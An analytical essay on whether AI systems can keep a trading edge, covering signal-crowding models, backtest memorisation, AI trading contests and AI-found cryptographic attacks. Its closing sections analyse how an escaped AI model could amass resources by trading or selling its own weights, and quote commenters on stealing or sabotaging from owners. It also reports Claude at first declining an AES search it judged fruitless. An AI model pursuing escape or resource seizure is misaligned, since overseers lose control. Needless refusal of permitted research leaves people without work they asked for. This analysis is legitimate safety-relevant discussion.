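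Such omissions make the measured advantage too small. Let d be the monthly advantage of using AI, and suppose that a fraction m of the supposedly ordinary funds use it secretly and just as well. Their average return rises by m × d, so the measured gap is only

d(1 − m)

If d stayed at 0.50 points but m rose from zero to 70%, the gap would shrink to 0.15. AI would still help its users as much as before, but a researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that it had stopped working. The decline since 2017 could therefore partly reflect other funds quietly adopting AI. Either way, an early user would lose much of its lead over other funds.

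*The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance* uses a different measure, classifying funds by their AI talent. By that test, about 16% of funds use AI (1,091 of 6,984). But a researcher quoted in SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) points out that many funds hire such people for marketing or to improve their customer platform.

### Meng and Chen's half-life

Crowding among AI users is also the mechanism behind the half-lives in Meng and Chen's model, 58 months without AI and 18 months with it. Their formula is

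h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

The rate at which the signal would fade without AI is θ, and the extra decay from AI use is δ. Based on how returns fell after academic publication, θ is set at 0.012 a month. Without AI, the signal's half-life is 0.693 / 0.012, or 58 months. If δ is 0.0265, the total decay rate is 0.0385 and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.0385, or 18 months.

Meng and Chen present the 18 months as a result of the model, but their calibration table lists it as an input. They assume that new signals now last 18 months, and then solve for the δ that makes the formula agree:

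δ = 0.012 × (58/18 − 1) ≈ 0.0265

The formula therefore cannot confirm that signals fade this fast. It can only attribute the faster fading to AI once somebody has measured it.

Meng and Chen simulated the portfolios and returns in the paper's empirical part, with settings chosen to resemble real ones. In the simulation, institutions' portfolios become 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, and the returns of AI funds bunch together. Meng and Chen acknowledge that this is not causal evidence. The real data in the paper are mostly counts of AI-related words in company filings, and these counts rose more than fiftyfold.

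Meng and Chen call it their most distinctive prediction that AI funds' returns will move together. The low correlations in the 2026 version of Chen, Sialm and Xu's study are evidence against this, though the 2025 version would have supported it.

The model's extra decay is δ = Nφρa/λ, where N is the number of investors, φ is the fraction using AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, a is how aggressively they trade and λ is price impact. If N, a and λ stay the same, δ is proportional to φ × ρ. In the hedge fund data, φ and ρ are much lower than Meng and Chen's values of 70% and 0.6.

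| Investors using AI (φ) | Correlation of signals (ρ) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 18 months |
| 16% | 0.6 | 38 months |
| 2.7% | 0.6 | 53 months |
| 70% | 0.021 | 54 months |
| 2.7% | 0.021 | 58 months |

The 2.7% is the share of the funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's sample that were AI-driven in 2023. At that share, AI hardly affects the half-life, whatever the correlation. The 0.021 is a correlation between returns, not signals, so the last two rows are only a rough guide.

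Definitions explain only part of the gap between 70% and 2.7%. Meng and Chen's 70% is supposed to cover only institutions that use AI to make forecasts or choose portfolios, which is close to what Chen, Sialm and Xu looked for. It is supposed to exclude those that only use algorithms to place orders or chatbots to summarise reports. A manager who uses a chatbot that way could still count in a broader survey that Meng and Chen cite, in which 91% of asset managers use AI or plan to. If both the 70% and the 2.7% were right for hedge funds, about 25 out of 26 funds that use AI would have to leave it out of their descriptions.

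The two figures also cover different investors. Large trading firms such as Hudson River Trading use their own money and are not hedge funds, yet they account for a lot of trading. How fast a signal decays depends on the share of trading that uses it, so φ could be far above 2.7% in some markets. A figure of 70% would still be hard to defend for the market as a whole, because Meng and Chen derived it from how similar simulated portfolios had become.

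They also argue that finding new signals will not protect anyone's returns, because AI systems that scan new research papers can copy a signal within days. This may be true of published signals, but secret signals do not appear in the papers these systems scan.

### Trading on headlines

Language models gave every investor a cheap way to judge the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 score headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. The scores predicted the direction of the immediate price reaction correctly on about 90% of days, but nobody could have traded on that in time. They also predicted the slower price movement that followed, especially for small companies and bad news.

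The returns from trading on the scores declined as more people used language models. Crowding would produce this pattern, since anyone can get the same signal by giving the same headline to the same model. The timing alone does not prove that crowding caused the decline, because other traders were also getting faster. The signal worked best in small companies' shares and in bets against companies with bad news, where it is hardest to use.

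A small timing error in a backtest can make this kind of strategy look far more profitable than it is. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys shares after good earnings news and bets against them after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many backtests do, the rule made 0.32% a trade. When the rule could trade only after each headline appeared, it lost 0.07% a trade. Most of the false profit came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, because the rule traded at a closing price set before the news.

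### Backtests that remember the future

A language model's training data may also cover the period used to test its simulated trading. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their returns in two half-year periods when the market rose by almost the same amount, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50 to 72% lower in the 2024 period, which the training data did not cover.

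Some of that fall could be decay. The periods are 39 months apart, and a signal with a 58-month half-life would lose 37% of its return in that time. With only one pair of periods, luck could also have played a large part. But Li and colleagues tested the memory of GPT-4o and two other models with 2,000 questions about past prices and events, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day, and the models scored above 85% on average. When the researchers changed important facts in the agents' inputs, 69 to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

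Wang found the same problem in a newer model. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna estimated how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an error range that included zero. A developer who tests an AI agent on years covered by its training can therefore mistake memorized price movements for a secret strategy.

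Published research on AI trading often lacks basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of AI agents that made trades in real or simulated markets. Only 50 reported a test that kept past and future data properly separate, and only 47 reported trading costs.

### Tests without hindsight

Wang tried to remove these errors in the main experiment. Six models from four companies traded shares of 56 large American companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The models saw each headline only after its publication, and Wang hid the companies' names in some runs. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant excess return. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

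A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0% in the 2026 period, compared with 12.1% for the market. No model averaged more than 8.1%. The agents' choices did about as well as random picks from the same industry. Removing the headlines, or replacing them with headlines about another company, did not make the agents' choices measurably worse.

All five models that traded regularly tended to buy shares with good news, but this tendency had almost no relation to returns over the next week. So models from different companies can share a trading pattern that makes no money. If many investors followed these models, their buying would push up the prices of the same shares.

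A single run in Wang's test would need an excess return of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck, so only the average over many runs is informative. The models were also small or mid-size, not the strongest available in late 2026, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that larger models forecast better. Wang also gave every agent the same public information about some of the world's most closely watched companies, where a secret strategy is least likely to be found.

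Contests with real money rule out hindsight because the models trade before anyone knows the outcome. In Alpha Arena, run by the American AI lab Nof1, six leading models each received $10,000 in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. They could borrow up to 20 times their money and had price data but no news. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22%, DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, and the other four lost between 31 and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different figures for some of the losers, but in both accounts the six models together lost between 28 and 30%.

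In a second round that November and December, eight models traded contracts based on American technology shares under four sets of rules. The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 35% gain in an account where it could see its rivals' rankings.

Trading costs probably caused much of the loss. Under the same rules, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen, the winner of the first round, made 1,418. If each trade were as large as the account and cost 0.05%, the costs would come to 8% of the starting money for Grok and 71% for Qwen. An agent would need a very good signal to overcome such costs.

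These rounds were short, and the models are now a year old. Nof1 plans a longer season with its own model, but that season had not started by November 27, 2026. Sina cites a tally of 11 similar contests, which is more useful than either round alone. The median model made money in only two of them.

Some results are better. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a Tsinghua University test on Chinese shares with the companies' identities hidden. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the market gained 36.9%, but another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. The results varied so much that the best model's gain is a poor guide to what a user could have expected when choosing a model at the start. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) concludes that language models can beat the market, but not reliably when they trade on their own.

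### Whether successful users stay silent

Anyone whose AI could beat the market would have good reason not to enter a public contest. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues that the trading bots people show off are mostly crude experiments by outsiders, while hedge funds keep quiet about what they do. A successful outsider would soon learn that trading pays better than attracting followers. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* adds that professionals have especially little reason to reveal a strategy with limited capacity.

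The objection is sound, and its strength depends on how likely a success is to become public. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody has a highly profitable AI strategy. If such a strategy had an 80% chance of becoming known, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to 17%. If it had a 10% chance, your estimate should fall only to 47%. The second case is more realistic for a strategy that its owner is trying to hide, so the public failures are weak evidence about what the best firms have.

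But funds also keep quiet about AI projects that lose money, so their silence is not evidence of success either. The uses they do disclose are modest. Sury reports that Man Group uses AI to draft reasons for trades and find anomalies in data, and that Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its system suggests. A fund with a better use of AI would presumably disclose the same things.

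Secret trading still affects prices, which everyone can see. If firms were quietly making money from headlines, the profit left for others would shrink, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that it did. Wang found that in 2026 no measurable profit was left in trading on a headline an hour after it appeared. Some traders are evidently acting on the news very quickly, though they may not be using language models.

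This check works only for signals that outsiders already know to look for. If a fund has found a new signal and trades it in small amounts, researchers have no obvious price pattern to examine. Even public text may contain such signals. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) found that language models could extract information from text published before their training ended, and that this information was associated with later share returns beyond what standard measures of value captured. The association may be too weak to yield a profit after trading costs, but it suggests that prices did not reflect everything in the text.

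The contests are better evidence about newcomers than about hedge funds. An agent that starts with a widely available model, public prices and $10,000 is in a similar position to the entrants in Alpha Arena, most of which lost money. It would also lack the unpublished know-how of professional traders. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* notes that coding agents often cannot find crucial steps of a good trading process because nobody has published them. A more capable agent might work out these steps itself.

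Keeping a strategy secret does not stop other people from searching for it. The hedge fund WorldQuant runs an annual contest in which university students build trading models. KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest* reports that registrations almost doubled in 2026, partly because AI has made the models easier to build.

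## Staying ahead by replacing strategies as they fade

A firm whose strategies keep losing their value can still earn excess returns for decades, as long as it finds new ones fast enough. From outside, its record looks much like that of a firm with a single lasting secret. But if both stopped doing research, the firm with the lasting secret would carry on as before, while the other firm's profits would shrink as its strategies faded. Medallion, which Renaissance constantly revises, probably depends on replacing old strategies.

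### How many strategies a firm holds

Suppose a firm finds g strategies a year, and each dies at a rate of h a year, either because a competitor finds it or because it stops working. The number the firm holds, S, changes at the rate

dS/dt = g − hS

The number of strategies a firm holds, S, stops changing when the firm loses strategies as fast as it finds them. This happens at S = g/h, where g is the number of strategies it finds each year and h is the yearly rate at which it loses them. A firm that finds 10 strategies a year, with h at 0.5, holds 20 on average, and each lasts an average of two years.

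The number of strategies a firm has at any time varies by chance. If finds and losses happen independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, so a firm that averages one strategy has none 37% of the time, while a firm that averages 20 practically never runs out.

The ratio g/h gives the number of working strategies but not how much they earn, and a strategy with half the edge of another earns only an eighth as much. The ratio also leaves out any strategy that a competitor has found, though the first finder may keep part of the profit.

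### What faster searching does

AI could change both g and h, because the searches that give a firm new strategies also expose its rivals' old ones. Suppose 21 similar firms are searching, and each finds any particular strategy at a rate of 0.025 a year. Each strategy a firm owns has 20 rivals looking for it, so h is 20 × 0.025, or 0.5. If 400 strategies are undiscovered, each firm finds 0.025 × 400, or 10, a year, and together the firms find 210. Suppose also that new products, new data and changes in people's habits create another 210 a year.

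| Situation | Found per year (g) | Death rate (h) | Strategies held (g/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Every firm searches twice as fast, 400 still undiscovered | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Only this firm searches twice as fast | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Every firm except this one searches twice as fast | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Every firm searches twice as fast, undiscovered supply falls to 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

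If AI doubles every firm's speed and the supply doesn't shrink, a firm has as many strategies as before but has to replace them twice as often. If it stopped searching, it would lose half of them in about 8 months instead of 17. Its testing costs would also double unless AI made testing cheaper.

If only one firm doubles its search speed, its stock grows slowly, to 28 strategies after one year, 33 after two and 37 after four. The effect on its rivals is small, because it is only one of the 20 firms looking for each rival's strategies. The death rate of those strategies rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and each rival's stock falls from 20 to 19.

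If all 21 firms in this example sped up, they would at first find 420 strategies a year, while only 210 new ones appeared. The supply of undiscovered strategies would shrink towards 200, and each firm's discoveries would fall back towards 10 a year, but its strategies would still fade twice as fast as before AI. Each firm's stock would fall from 20 strategies to 17 after one year, 14 after two and 12 after three. If no new strategies appeared, it would have fewer than four left after three years.

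If everyone searches faster, the typical firm therefore has fewer secret strategies unless new opportunities also appear faster. They might, because AI is creating new products and markets, and when AI traders all make the same mistake, others can profit from it. But nobody has measured how many profitable strategies remain undiscovered or how quickly new ones appear, so it is hard to say which row of the table best describes the next few years.

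### What only the leading system can find

The firms in this example differ only in speed. A more capable AI system may also find strategies that weaker ones would miss however long they searched. Those strategies are safe from independent rediscovery until a competitor has a system that can find them, so the exclusive period is roughly

capability lag + the competitor's search time

The capability lag is the time by which a competitor's AI systems trail the leader's. Because the lag starts when the leader's system is ready, the leader's exclusive period is the lag plus the competitor's search time, minus the leader's own search time. If the lag is four months and both parties need a month to find the strategy, the exclusive period is four months.

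The lag matters most for strategies that are easy to find with the right model. A four-month lag accounts for most of the exclusive period if the competitor's search then takes ten days, but it hardly matters if the search takes 27 years.

The best data on capability lags compare proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

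These lags keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. A competitor that relies on open-weight models therefore usually trails by more than the lag at release.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not public. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to secret strategies, because developers can tune a model to a public test,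 even unintentionally, but not to a strategy that nobody has found.

The lag behind a laboratory's best internal model is even longer. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI used an internal model for its Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) links to a result from an unreleased research version of Claude. If a laboratory uses a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, users of open-weight models are five months behind the laboratory.

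There is little evidence, though, about how far a leading laboratory is ahead of its nearest competitor, which is usually another laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, so the lag between the leading laboratories may be only weeks in some fields.

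A steady lead can produce lasting profits even if each strategy is short-lived. Suppose the leader's newest models let it find 60 strategies a year before anyone else, and competitors find each one four months later. The leader then has 60 × 4/12 = 20 strategies to itself at any time. If the lag shrinks to one month, the leader has only five.

### What two years of expert review missed

More capable systems help only if there is something left to find. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets computers check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

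HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a high-dimensional space, and uses a transformation to hide the lattice's structure. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, which cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

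The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Claude ran as several cooperating agents, and two of them looked into the crucial idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work.

In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude at first refused to look for better attacks because it thought there was nothing easy left to find. After a researcher urged it to keep trying, it found a way to make the best known attack on a weakened version of the cipher 200 to 800 times faster. An AI agent that has read a lot about efficient markets may likewise give up looking for new trading strategies because it assumes somebody would already have found them, so some strategies could stay undiscovered.

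HAWK is good evidence that a heavily searched area can hide something valuable, but weaker evidence that AI can find things far beyond the reach of human experts. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent, who had made progress towards an attack, thought in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, adds that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients.

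Another group was working on the problem at the time. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a much faster attack that depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent about two days testing it with the help of AI models and traced a problem to the fourth assumption. Within a week of publication, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm was slower than they had claimed.

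This competition suggests the attack would not have stayed exclusive for long. Leiden University reports that someone else reached similar results later in the week of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, so it was at least four weeks ahead of this person. But we can't use that gap to measure how long the attack would have stayed exclusive, because the person may have seen the announcement, and just knowing that an attack existed would have been a big hint.

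The $100,000 is also the cost of a successful search. Including searches that found little or nothing would raise the average cost per discovery, and Anthropic does not say how many of those there were. It does report smaller gains elsewhere, including improvements of less than tenfold on attacks against three other widely studied algorithms. Checking results also takes time. Two researchers spent nearly a month verifying the AES attack, which Claude had found in about a week.

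### An agent that starts with little money

An AI agent with $10,000 has to consider how long its strategies last as well as how much they earn. A strategy that earns 10% a month, compounded, over a six-month exclusive period would turn the $10,000 into about $17,700. To reach $100,000 in those six months, the agent would have to earn 47% a month, and to reach $1 million, 115% a month.

The alternative is to use several strategies in succession. At 10% a month, $10,000 takes 48 months to become $1 million, so the agent needs eight strategies in a row if each lasts six months. If the agent starts looking for a replacement only when the old strategy fails, and each search takes two months, the total rises to 62 months.

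The agent could avoid most of these gaps by holding several strategies at once. With an average of one strategy, it would have at least one 63% of the time and would take roughly 76 months to reach $1 million. With an average of three, it would have at least one 95% of the time and take about 51 months. Holding more than three hardly helps a small account, which has too little money to use the full capacity of even one good strategy. A large account gains from more strategies because each one adds capacity.

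Searching also costs a small agent a larger share of its money. If the agent in this example earns 10% every month and spends $500 a month on computing, it needs about 56 months to reach $1 million. If it spends $1,000 a month, its costs equal its profits and it never grows. A search like the one that broke HAWK would cost ten times its capital. A fund with $10 billion could pay for the same search with a thousandth of 1% of its capital.

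### A widely used model or a system ahead of the rest

If the agent is a copy of a model that everyone can use, its competitors can run the same search with far more money. Hall describes two groups that used one newly released model to prove essentially the same cryptographic result. Suppose competitors together make a million runs a day and the agent makes 100. If all the runs are equally good, the agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the first to find any particular strategy. If the whole market finds 210 strategies a year, the agent would be first about once every 48 years.

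The agent would do better if its runs differed from everyone else's. They might differ because it has private data or a record of failed experiments, or because it happens to look at a market that others have ignored. It might also be willing to break the law, but then its advantage might not come from secrecy, since competitors may know a criminal method and choose not to use it.

An escaped copy of an unreleased model is in a better position, because the public cannot yet run the same search. But the developer can, with many more computers, and other laboratories may have models that are nearly as good. Once the developer releases the model, anyone can pay to use it without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. If the release comes two months after the escape, the escaped copy has only a two-month lead over the public, which is enough for a gain of 21% at 10% a month.

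During those two months, an agent that makes 100 runs a day can make about 6,000. It will almost certainly find a strategy that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding, but it has only a 0.6% chance of finding one if the chance per run is 1 in 1,000,000. So it will mostly find strategies that competitors can also find soon after the model's release. To find the rarer ones, it needs more computing power than it can yet afford.

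As long as a system stayed ahead of competitors' models, it could keep replacing its strategies with ones those models could not find. It might stay ahead by continuing to improve itself, or because its developer never released the model and rivals could not match it.

### Selling the model itself

An escaped AI might raise money faster by selling a copy of itself than by trading. Xu and Shulman first consider the objection that the developer would have 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources. The AI could grow faster because it would not have to spend resources on making itself safe, but that advantage would have to be very large to close the gap. They answer that the AI also carries valuable intellectual property, much as the hedge fund's employee carries its trading strategies. The AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could be worth a great deal to the developer's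 competitors.

In Xu and Shulman's example, a company, Alpha, has spent $1 trillion training the AI, and a monopoly on models of that quality is worth one to three times the training cost. A competitor, Beta, would capture 10 to 50% of the market, and competition would halve the total profit. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, and even the lower figure would make the AI rich immediately. The lower figure is $1 trillion × ½ × 10%. The same calculation at the upper end gives $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion, so the $1.5 trillion seems to leave out the effect of competition.

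Ben Pace, commenting on the post, objected that a second seller can often cut profits by much more than half, because the two can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this would work out and had found no data in a brief search. In the shared trade described earlier, a second user reduces the combined profit by only 14%, while Holden and Subrahmanyam's two identical insiders lose nearly all of theirs. Two companies selling the same model would be closer to the insiders, unless a shortage of computing power kept prices up or customers had reasons to prefer one company.

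The capability lag also limits the price. If Beta expects to download an equally good model for free in four months, it should pay no more than it can earn from its head start. The AI might also sell the same weights to somebody else the next day. And the sale would let Beta find whatever strategies the AI was still using, so the AI would have to choose between selling the model and using its lead to trade.

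Xu and Shulman's argument is stronger if an AI's developer is far ahead and models of its quality would be worth a large part of the world economy. They expect investors to anticipate this and spend heavily on training. They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if an AI capable of taking over the world is worth building, somebody could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker one. On this view, the escaped AI carries something very valuable, but others have systems that are only slightly weaker.

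Donald Hobson, another commenter, rejected the comparison of resources altogether. The gap of 100 to 1,000,000 times matters only if resources are a well-defined quantity that an agent can increase only slowly by reinvesting, and if the richer side can withstand sabotage by a much poorer one. Hobson thinks these assumptions are plainly false. An AI could steal money, sabotage a company, or use the owners' assets for its own purposes while leaving them nominally in charge.

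The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, citing the conquistadors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, who defeated far larger forces than their own. He said that in the AI case, the escaped copy would be free of the legal and ethical limits on its developer, and the copy still inside the company might refuse to cooperate. But the developer could more easily call on the government to use force.

If Hobson is right, an AI would not have to earn its resources, so estimating how fast it could grow through trading would not help much in predicting how powerful it could become. But he assumes in his examples that the AI could steal or deceive on a large scale without anyone stopping it, and he gives no evidence of how likely that is. An AI that expects punishment for theft would still have to trade, as in Thompson's model.
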